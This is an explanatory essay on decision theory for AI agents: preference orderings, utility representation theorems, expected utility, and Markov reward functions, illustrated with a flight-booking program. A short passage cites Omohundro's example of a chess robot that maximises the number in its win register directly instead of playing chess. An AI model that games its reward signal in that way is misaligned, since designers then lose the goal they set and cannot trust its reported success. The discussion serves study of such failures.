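# Modelling AI Agents with Fixed, Transitive Utility Functions

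## Preferences, utility functions and the agents they describe

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe how people choose, or ought to choose. AI researchers also use them, both to build artificial agents and to describe existing ones. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a chess program, or a language model that books flights. The simplest utility-function model gives the agent one function that never changes, so the agent never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

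The word "utility" can mislead because Bentham and Mill used it to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people prefer whatever gives them more utility in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits Vilfredo Pareto with making preference the basic notion instead. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should limit themselves to whether people prefer one option to another. Utility then became a number that theorists construct from preferences. In this later sense, software can have a utility function without enjoying anything.

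### Ranking the options

Suppose a program books business travel, and each request ends in a direct flight (D), a one-stop flight (S) or no trip (N). The program ranks D above S and S above N, written D ≻ S ≻ N. This ranking is a preference relation, a record of which options an agent ranks above, below or equal to which others.

Theorists usually start from weak preference. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B by the agent's ranking, and the other relations follow from it:

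- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ~ B: both hold.

If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, which is a different thing from indifference and needs separate treatment.

A preference relation is complete if, for every two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends this assumption on practical grounds, because an agent has to do something, and by acting it implicitly prefers one outcome to the other. The strength of this defence depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness is guaranteed, since the agent always makes some choice. If they are judgements about which option is better, an agent can lack a judgement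 about some pairs. The entry's example is a choice between making two more people literate and helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Completeness is easy to satisfy with three travel outcomes, since there are only three pairs to rank.

Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The same then goes for strict preference. It sounds almost too obvious to state, but ordinary-looking code can violate it. Suppose the program compares any two flights by journey time if the times differ by more than an hour, and by price otherwise. Give it these three:

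| Flight | Journey time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 h 00 min | $300 |
| Y | 5 h 50 min | $200 |
| Z | 6 h 40 min | $100 |

X and Y are close in time, so the agent prefers Y, which is cheaper. Y and Z are also close in time, so it prefers Z for the same reason. But X and Z are an hour and forty minutes apart, so time now matters more than price and the agent prefers X. These preferences form a cycle, Z ≻ Y ≻ X ≻ Z, with no best flight. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but the cycle arises because the agent switches standards between them. Whether someone could exploit the cycle to drain the agent's money is a separate question, known as the money pump problem.

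### From an order to numbers

A utility function u represents a preference relation when u(A) ≥ u(B) holds exactly when A ≽ B does. For the booking agent, u(D) = 3, u(S) = 2 and u(N) = 1 will do. So will 100, 2 and 1, or 0, −5 and −6. All three assignments record D ≻ S ≻ N and nothing else. Utility in this sense is ordinal: only the order of the numbers means anything, and any change that keeps the order is harmless. (Which preference relations have such a function at all is a matter for axioms and proofs.)

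When an agent knows what each action will lead to, the order of its preferences is enough to determine its choice. If the direct flight is full and the choice is between S and N, the agent books S under all of those assignments. Order is also enough for some reasoning about an opponent. Russell and Song note in *Rational Decisions*, a set of Berkeley course slides, that a game-playing program that judges each move by its worst case needs only the correct ordering of positions.

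This no longer holds when payoffs are averaged. The same slides give an example in which the payoffs 0, 40, 20 and 30 are squared to get 0, 1,600, 400 and 900, which keeps them in the same order. Before squaring, a coin toss between 0 and 40 averages 20, less than the 25 from a coin toss between 20 and 30. After squaring, the first toss averages 800 and the second 650, so the ranking of the two gambles reverses.

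### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Decision theorists write [p: D, 1−p: N] for the lottery that gives a direct flight with probability p and no trip otherwise. The booking agent can offer the traveller this lottery by putting them on the waiting list for the direct flight. If no seat comes free, the traveller has no trip, because the one-stop flight will have sold out in the meantime.

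The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. With the numbers 3, 2, 1 the waiting list has expected utility

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p,

and the certain one-stop flight has utility 2. The waiting list wins only if p is above one half. With the numbers 100, 2, 1 the formula becomes 1 + 99p, and the waiting list wins as soon as p exceeds 1/99, or about one per cent. Suppose a seat comes free one time in four:

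| | Numbers 3, 2, 1 | Numbers 100, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-stop flight for certain | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting list, p = 1/4 | 1.5 | 25.75 |
| What the agent books | One-stop flight | Waiting list |

Both agents rank the three outcomes identically, and one of them leaves three travellers in four at home.

An agent that chooses by expected utility needs a cardinal utility function, meaning one in which the relative sizes of the differences between the numbers are meaningful. These differences determine how far up the scale an option sits between the worst and the best. On the first set of numbers, the one-stop flight is halfway between no trip and a direct flight, while on the second it is one ninety-ninth of the way up. Each fraction is also the probability at which that agent is indifferent between the waiting list and the one-stop flight, so finding that probability measures the fraction. In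 an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up their utility scale.

The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant a and adding any constant b doesn't change any choice between lotteries. With a = 20 and b = −10, the numbers 3, 2, 1 become 50, 30, 10 and the agent's bookings stay the same, but no choice of a and b turns them into 100, 2, 1.

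Cardinal utilities don't allow comparisons between agents. Two people can share the holiday ranking, and even the three-quarters figure, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. Utility also differs from money. Poole and Mackworth observe that most people would take a million dollars over a coin toss for two million or nothing, although the average payout is the same. So we can't infer the difference in utility between D and S from the difference in fares.

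Utilities also apply to whole outcomes and don't always split into a value for each part. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a purchasing agent that books a plane and a hotel for the same day. Booking both has utility 100, booking neither has 20, and booking only one has 0 or 10, depending on which, so a partial booking is worse than none. D, S and N are also best read as complete accounts of how the request turned out.

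### A specification or a description

People use utility functions for two quite different jobs, and much confusion about AI agents comes from sliding between them.

In the first case, the function specifies what the agent should bring about. A designer writes the function first, then builds or trains an agent to pursue it. Russell and Song write, "We hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge". The agent's preferences start out as someone else's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a designer who has a goal for a separate learning agent and conveys it through a learning signal. The designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, a travel manager hears whether an employee arrived fit to work, while the booking program registers only a confirmed ticket.

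A specification therefore raises the question of whose ranking it is. Poole and Mackworth ask this about a medical program sold to doctors. The program's advice could reflect the values of the patient, the doctor, the company or whoever is paying. For the booking agent, the employee might put the direct flight far above the one-stop flight, while the finance department puts the cheaper one first. In the same textbook, Poole and Mackworth discuss spending money to protect schoolchildren from earthquakes, and warn that a society that avoids assigning utilities openly will get AI tools with someone else's utilities built in.

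The second use of a utility function is to describe an agent. An observer watches the agent choose, or asks it questions, and looks for numbers that fit the results. Economists do this with consumers, and researchers now do it with language models. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of these numbers. Realists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. Constructivists take it to be a convenient way of writing the preferences down. The mathematics does not settle the dispute, because an agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility may fit some other representation equally well. Thoma argues that to infer real desires from behaviour, the observer must also assume that the choices reflect the agent's preferences, that those preferences mostly obey the axioms, and that the fitted numbers match what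 is going on inside the agent, which is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend.

A program can act as if it maximises a utility function without containing one. For example, it can play perfect tic-tac-toe from a lookup table that pairs every position with a move. Its play is fully consistent with maximising the chance of winning, yet it stores no utilities and calculates no averages. Russell and Song use this example to show why rational behaviour doesn't require representing utilities. Similarly, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by what it does, and define the designer's task as finding the program that performs best on the available hardware. That program need not contain the measure used to select it.

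Three claims about an agent therefore need separate evidence:

1. A utility function can represent its choices.
2. The agent contains that function, or something that does its work.
3. The function predicts what the agent will do next.

The tic-tac-toe table satisfies the first and third but fails the second. An observer who fits numbers to a hundred past bookings has evidence for the first, but may still be wrong about the next booking if it differs from the others in a relevant way.

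The same utility function often describes one agent and specifies another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the standard ways of training AI systems on human judgements, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Engineers fit such a function to people and then have the system optimise it, so any errors in the fit become part of the system's specification.

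### What "fixed" and "transitive" add

Transitivity is a consistency condition on preferences at one time, while fixity means that preferences do not change over time. Neither guarantees the other. An agent that ranks D ≻ S ≻ N on Monday and S ≻ D ≻ N on Tuesday has transitive preferences on both days but no fixed utility function. An agent that always prefers D to S, S to N and N to D has fixed preferences but no utility function, because its utilities would have to satisfy u(D) > u(S) > u(N) > u(D). The word "transitive" is therefore strictly redundant once there is a utility function, but it is useful because an observer can check a record of choices for transitivity before fitting any numbers.

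The check is informative only if the observer decides in advance which outcomes count as the same. Thoma points out that anyone can remove a cycle by splitting an option in two, so that "Z when the alternative is X" and "Z when the alternative is Y" become separate outcomes with separate places in the ranking. If this is always allowed, no pattern of choice counts as intransitive. Preferences that change over time could likewise be described as fixed by treating a direct flight on Monday and a direct flight on Tuesday as different outcomes. The booking agent example rules out both moves by stipulating exactly three outcomes, but real agents have no such predefined list.

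An agent with a fixed utility function can still change its behaviour when its beliefs change. Take the agent with utilities 3, 2 and 1, which turned down the waiting list when a seat came free one time in four. If it learns that the true figure is seven in ten, the expected utility of the waiting list rises to 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and the agent switches with its utilities unchanged. A designer can check whether the beliefs or the utilities changed if the program stores them separately, but an outside observer who sees only the switch can't tell.

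*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the utility function as part of the agent's definition, which the designer must supply from the first time step, possibly before the agent knows much about its surroundings. The designer may then have to identify things by description, such as a person by name and address. As the agent learns, that description may come to refer to something different in its model of the world, even if the text of the function stays the same.

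### The order of the work

Modelling an agent with a fixed, transitive utility function begins with the mathematics of which preference relations such a function can represent and how to compute its values. A designer can then give the function to an agent, and has to keep it from changing. All of this assumes that the agent's preferences rank every option, so the next steps are to examine how the model changes when some options are unranked, and then to check whether the agent's preferences leave it open to exploitation. After that, researchers measure people's utilities by asking questions or infer them from behaviour. Measurement is hardest for language models, because nobody wrote down a utility function for them. Researchers first test whether one function fits a language model's choices, and then whether the fitted function predicts what the language model does.

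## Turning a preference ordering into a utility function

When there are few options, we can build a utility function by counting. Each option gets one point for every option it beats or ties, including itself. In symbols, u(A) is the number of options B for which A ≽ B. The booking program ranks a direct flight (D), a one-stop flight (S) and no trip (N) as D ≻ S ≻ N, so D gets three points, S two and N one.

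Counting always works if the preferences are complete and transitive. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A beats or ties everything that B beats or ties, so A has at least as many points as B. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness. B then has a point for everything A has a point for, plus one for B itself, which A neither beats nor ties, so B's total is strictly higher. A therefore has at least as many points as B exactly when A ≽ B, as the definition of a utility function requires.

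In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove the same result by elimination. They give utility 1 to the worst option, or to all of the worst if several tie, then remove it and give 2 to the worst of what remains, and so on. Their example is a cinemagoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. In a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, the seat at the right-hand end of the front row gets 1 and the seat at the left-hand end of the back row gets 2,000. So a person can give one feature absolute priority over another and still have a utility function, at least when the number of seats is finite.

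Both methods fail when preferences form a cycle. The earlier agent that switched between journey time and price ended up with Z ≻ Y ≻ X ≻ Z. Counting gives each flight two points, one for itself and one for the flight it beats. But equal points mean indifference, and this agent isn't indifferent between any two flights. Elimination can't start, because no flight is worst. No other method can work either, since it would have to assign numbers with u(Z) > u(Y) > u(X) > u(Z), which is impossible. Numbers also can't represent a preferential gap, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. On a finite set, then, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

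### Infinitely many options

Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that even two prizes generate an uncountably infinite set of lotteries, one for every probability between 0 and 1.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that a complete, transitive ordering has a utility function whenever its indifference classes (groups of equally good options) are countable, even if there are infinitely many of them. Countable means that the classes can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The first class on the list gets 0. The m-th class gets m if it is better than all the earlier ones and −m if it is worse than all of them. Otherwise, it gets a fraction between the numbers of the closest earlier classes above and below it. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers.

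Complete and transitive preferences can lack a utility function when there are too many options to list, as with the real numbers. The lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* give a simple counterexample, in which each option pairs a real number with either 1 or 2. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie. Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. For example, an agent booking flights might always take the shorter flight, however slight the difference, and choose the one with breakfast only when the flights are exactly equal in length.

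Suppose some function u represented the breakfast rule. For each journey time, the flight with breakfast would have a higher utility than the flight without, and the gap between the two numbers would contain a fraction. The gaps for different journey times can't overlap, because every shorter flight beats every longer one, so each journey time would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such u exists.

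In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences over an ordinary space of quantities, such as all combinations of journey time and price, have a continuous utility function if the preferences are also continuous. Continuity means that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the sequence gets closer and closer to an option A, then A is also at least as good as B. The same must hold for "at most as good".

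The breakfast rule fails this condition. A flight without breakfast ranks above a five-hour flight with breakfast if it is shorter by a second, a thousandth of a second, or any smaller amount. But when the difference shrinks to zero, the flight without breakfast ranks below the other. Debreu's condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that cares only whether a flight takes less than five hours also changes its ranking abruptly, but assigning 1 to flights under five hours and 0 to all others represents its preferences.

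Real timetables are finite, so the breakfast rule causes no problem in practice. Strict priorities matter more when the options are lotteries, because probabilities can be arbitrarily small.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Debreu's theorem gives an ordinal function, whose values can't be meaningfully averaged. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries a probability-weighted average of utilities can represent. They start with a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. A compound lottery counts as the same option as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities, so a half chance of a half chance of D is a quarter chance of D. The model therefore excludes an agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw.

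The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

1. Completeness, which excludes preferential gaps. Over lotteries it covers far more than the ranking of D, S and N. The agent must also be able to compare, say, a 31 per cent chance of D with a 52 per cent chance of S. (Theorems without this axiom lead to other kinds of representation.)
2. Transitivity, which excludes cycles, now among lotteries as well as among outcomes.
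3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p at which B ~ [p: A, 1−p: C]. This excludes outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept, and outcomes so good that any chance of them is worth any risk.
4. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when [p: A, 1−p: C] ≽ [p: B, 1−p: C], for every C and every p above 0. This excludes preferences between A and B that depend on what the agent would have got otherwise.

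People who object to continuity usually have death in mind. Many would say that no probability of dying, however small, is worth accepting for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance that a car will kill them. That is a good reply about people, but a designer could build a program that does put avoiding one outcome above everything else. Suppose a booking program first minimises the chance of no trip and considers the chance of a direct flight only to break ties. It prefers S to every lottery with any chance of N, so no p makes it indifferent. It satisfies the other three axioms but, like the breakfast rule, has no utility function.

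The exact wording of continuity matters. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes out the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its continuity axiom says that whenever A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B. If A and B are both the direct flight (D) and C is no trip (N), the axiom implies that some gamble between D and N is better than D itself, which contradicts independence. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all of Li's axioms. The Lean check confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms fit any agent of interest. Restricting the continuity axiom to cases where A ≻ B ≻ C, as in the list above, removes the contradiction.

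### Constructing the function

The proof is also a recipe. Li follows the standard construction, which goes like this:

1. Find the best and worst outcomes. A finite set has both, by completeness and transitivity. Give the best utility 1 and the worst utility 0. (If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent between all the outcomes, and each gets 0.)
2. For every other outcome X, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Set u(X) = p. Continuity guarantees that there is such a p.
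3. Take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with the matching best-or-worst lottery. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement.
4. Multiply out the probabilities. What remains is a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Its chance of the best outcome is p₁u(X₁) + p₂u(X₂) + …, which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
5. Do the same with a second lottery. The agent prefers whichever has the higher chance of the best outcome.

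The last step relies on a higher chance of the best outcome always being better, which independence also guarantees. For example, suppose one lottery gives a 0.8 chance of D, another gives a 0.7 chance, and both give N otherwise. They share a 0.7 chance of D and a 0.2 chance of N, and differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives D and the second gives N. By independence, the shared parts don't affect the preference, so the agent prefers the 0.8 chance because it prefers D to N. For the same reason, the probability in step 2 is unique.

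Suppose the traveller is indifferent between S for certain and a lottery that gives D with probability 0.7 and N otherwise. Then u(D) = 1, u(S) = 0.7 and u(N) = 0. A lottery with a 0.8 chance of D, and N otherwise, has expected utility 0.8, so the traveller prefers it to S. In a lottery with a 0.3 chance of D, a 0.5 chance of S and a 0.2 chance of N, replacing S with its matching lottery adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the chance of D and brings it to 0.65. That is below 0.7, so the traveller prefers S for certain. Given the axioms, the traveller's one answer determines every comparison between lotteries over these three outcomes.

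The theorem also holds in reverse, since any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

As with any cardinal utilities, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The theorem adds that nothing else is. Suppose another function v also represents the traveller's preferences by its averages. The traveller is still indifferent between S and the 0.7 lottery, so

v(S) = 0.7 v(D) + 0.3 v(N) = v(N) + 0.7 (v(D) − v(N)).

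Let a = v(D) − v(N), which is positive, and b = v(N). Then v(S) = a × u(S) + b, and the same formula gives v(D) and v(N). So v is a positive affine transformation of u, which means it differs from u only in its zero and its unit. For example, if v(N) = 1 and v(D) = 5, then v(S) must be 3.8. The same argument applies to each additional outcome.

### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, but a real booking agent often has to estimate how likely a seat is to come free. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

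Savage replaced lotteries with acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A state is one way that things outside the agent's control might turn out. Joining the waiting list, for example, assigns D to the states in which a seat comes free and N to the rest. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which a seat comes free.

Bets show which of two events the agent considers more likely. If it prefers "D if a seat comes free, N otherwise" to "D if this coin lands heads, N otherwise", it considers a free seat more likely than heads. Comparisons with repeated coin tosses turn this ranking into numbers. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather bet on the seat than on any 716 of them, but would rather bet on any 717 of them than on the seat, its probability for the seat is between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.7. More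 tosses narrow this range. These probabilities make every act a lottery, so Savage could apply the earlier theorem to obtain the utilities. The expected utility of an act f is the sum of u(f(s)) × P(s) over all states s. The probabilities P are unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Savage needs six axioms for this when the outcomes are finite in number:

- P1: Preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
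- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to the preference between them.
- P3: The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state is the actual one.
- P4: The event on which the agent would rather bet doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- P5: The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: If the agent prefers g to f, it is possible to split the states into finitely many events so fine that changing the outcome of either act within any one event leaves the preference intact.

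P3 is meant to prevent us from mistaking an agent's desires for its beliefs. Suppose a traveller would rather have a direct flight if a conference goes ahead than if the organisers cancel it. This may be because the flight is useless without the conference, not because the traveller expects the conference to go ahead. Savage's remedy is to describe outcomes in full, so that "a direct flight to the conference" and "a direct flight to an empty hall" count as different outcomes.

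This remedy clashes with Savage's requirement that an agent have preferences over all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these acts become more absurd as the descriptions get fuller, such as one that delivers a direct flight to the conference in states where there is no conference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a similar objection by Luce and Suppes to constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, there must be an act that produces it even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. It is hard to see what a preference involving such an act would be, or how anyone could observe it.

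P2 also presupposes that the agent's acts don't influence which state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and divides the states by how long they will live. Smoking changes the chances of those states, so Savage's theory needs a different division, such as one based on how the smoker's body would react to tobacco. The modeller then needs to know something about the agent's beliefs before deriving them from preferences.

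Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids these difficulties by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. But it doesn't guarantee a unique probability function. Under Ethan Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely. Savage needs stronger assumptions to get a unique probability function, and anyone who claims to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices relies on those assumptions.

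### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
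| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. In the first choice, they don't want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. In the second, they will probably leave with nothing anyway, so one more losing ticket seems worth accepting for the larger prize.

Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery the person picks. By independence those tickets should make no difference. Without them L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4, so anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should prefer L4 to L3. The arithmetic confirms that no utilities fit both choices. If L2 has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then

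0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and if L3 has the higher expected utility in the second pair, the same inequality holds the other way round.

Someone with these preferences can still rank the four lotteries without a cycle, as L2 ≻ L1 ≻ L3 ≻ L4. L1 is above L3 because it pays more on tickets 35–100 and the same on the rest. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it, but no set of utilities for the prizes has averages that give the same ranking. An agent can therefore have a fixed, transitive utility function over lotteries without maximising expected utility, and a test that checks only for cycles will miss the difference. An observer who fits utilities to the prizes anyway will get at least one of the two choices wrong.

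Some decision theorists conclude that independence isn't a requirement of rationality. Others defend it by redescribing the outcomes, so that "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" is worse than plain "$0". This removes the conflict, much as an observer removes a cycle by splitting one option into two. In Savage's framework the redescription also creates a problem, because some acts will now give this outcome to people who were never offered a certain $2,400.

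### What follows about the agent

These results are often called representation theorems. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. It can do this without storing any utilities, like the tic-tac-toe table.

Even an agent that stores utilities may store different ones from those an observer would fit to its choices. One booking program stores the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 for D, S and N, and ranks lotteries by their expected value. A second program stores 1, 0.49 and 0. To score a lottery, it takes the square root of each number, averages the roots by probability, and squares the result. The two programs rank every lottery identically, so an observer can't tell from a program's choices whether it stores 0.7 or 0.49 for S. The uniqueness result doesn't settle this, because it applies only to functions whose expected values represent the preferences.

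Inferring that an agent has certain utilities from the fact that it can be represented as having them requires an extra premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. A constructivist can make the premise true by definition, but then the utilities no longer obviously explain the agent's choices. Lyle Zynda suggests instead that facts other than the agent's preferences might determine which representation is right. Such facts would be easy to find for the two booking programs, because anyone could read their code. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither establish what beliefs and utilities are nor justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

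The theorems also don't show that any given agent will obey the axioms. Osborne and Rubinstein invited readers to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, which took 36 questions. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15 per cent of them answered without violating transitivity. The median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter were inconsistent about one set in which two of the three packages were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. The questionnaire was long and tiring, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people tend to change their answers when someone points out an intransitivity, so some of the violations are probably slips. But an observer fitting a utility function has to work with the slips too. Arguments about exploitation address whether agents ought to obey the axioms, or will come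 under pressure to.

Finally, the numbers don't measure welfare. A parent who would die to save a child assigns a higher utility to dying than to outliving the child, but that doesn't mean dying is good for the parent. Similarly, the traveller's u(S) = 0.7 doesn't mean that a one-stop flight provides 70 per cent of the satisfaction of a direct one. The figure comes from a choice between a certainty and a gamble, so it also reflects how the traveller feels about risk. A more cautious traveller who enjoyed both flights just as much might need at least a 0.9 chance of the direct flight to give up the one-stop flight, and would then have u(S) = 0.9.

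## Giving an agent a utility function and keeping it fixed

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start with preferences and arrive at numbers, whereas a designer starts with the numbers. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, the rule is:

choose the a that maximises Σ P(o|a) u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

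The booking program followed this rule when it compared the waiting list with the one-stop flight. The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs, and the designer sets the utilities but must first decide what counts as an outcome.

### What the function ranges over

The travel examples assign utilities to end states: a direct flight, a one-stop flight or no trip. Such a function doesn't account for how the agent got there. If the agent holds seats on forty planes and then cancels thirty-nine, the result has the same utility as if it had booked only one.

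A utility function over whole histories, the full sequences of what the agent has observed and done, can penalise the cancellations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) assigns utilities to histories, partly because the designer can then make the agent's own actions part of the goal. The drawback is the number of histories. With ten possible combinations of action and observation at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, so the designer needs a formula rather than a list of utilities for each history.

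Designers can also define utility over sensor readings alone. The agent then always knows its utility, but it may find a way to raise it without doing the job. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it does best by increasing the number directly and ignoring chess. Omohundro proposes defining utility by what should happen in the world instead. The agent must then work out the state of the world from its sensors, so its utilities depend on its model of the world, which may change.

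### Rewards

Agents that learn by trial and error usually get their goals as rewards. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

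r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. "Markov" means the reward and the next state depend on the current step, not on how the agent reached it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

A discounted sum of separate rewards is a utility function over histories. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions under which this is true.

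The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to histories, already guarantee a reward of sorts. At each step, we can pay the agent the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But calculating the payment may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two ways for things to continue after it. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for which

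u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So a step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. The original wording uses indifference between lotteries instead of utilities. When γ(t) = 1, the lotteries are coin tosses. One gives "t then A" on heads and B on tails, and the other gives "t then B" on heads and A on tails. An agent that is indifferent between them doesn't mind which continuation t delays.

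Preferences over histories can be represented by a Markov reward function, possibly with a discount that varies from step to step, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The reward function is then unique except for its unit. Unlike adding a constant to a utility function, adding 1 to every reward can change what an agent does, because the agent may prolong a task to collect more of the extra reward.

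Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. In business travel, this could be a company's rule that staff fly out with one airline and back with another, so that a single strike can't ruin both legs. The states are "booking the outbound flight" and "booking the return", and the airlines are P and Q. If out(P) is the reward for flying out with P, and so on, the four policies have these values:

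| Policy | Allowed? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Out with P, back with Q | Yes | out(P) + γ back(Q) |
| Out with Q, back with P | Yes | out(Q) + γ back(P) |
| P both ways | No | out(P) + γ back(P) |
| Q both ways | No | out(Q) + γ back(Q) |

The two allowed policies have the same total value as the two forbidden ones, because the same four terms appear in both sums. The allowed policies therefore can't both beat the forbidden ones, and if they tie for best, all four policies tie. The company's rule violates the fifth axiom, since flying out with P makes Q better for the return and flying out with Q makes P better.

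A simple fix is to record the outbound airline in the state and give a reward of 1 for returning with the other one. So when a Markov reward can't express a task, the problem may be the designer's choice of what to include in the state. Some attitudes to risk also depend on this choice. Consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If its designer penalises variance in the total heavily enough, the agent should always make the total 1, which it can do only if it remembers what it received. But recording more in the state gives the agent more states to learn about.

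Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a designer who wants one fixed function may need to know in advance where the agent will work.

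Extra memory doesn't help with goals that violate the original four axioms. Suppose a company wants as much comfort as possible while keeping its average spending within budget. Package A is on budget and has comfort 1, B is $100 over budget and has comfort 3, and C is $100 under budget and has comfort 0. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the budget. But a coin flip between A and C averages $50 under budget with comfort 0.5, while a coin flip between B and C averages exactly on budget with comfort 1.5, so the company prefers the coin flip with B. This reversal violates independence, so no expected utility represents the company's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an abstract example of the same kind. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which rewards can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks,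 which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

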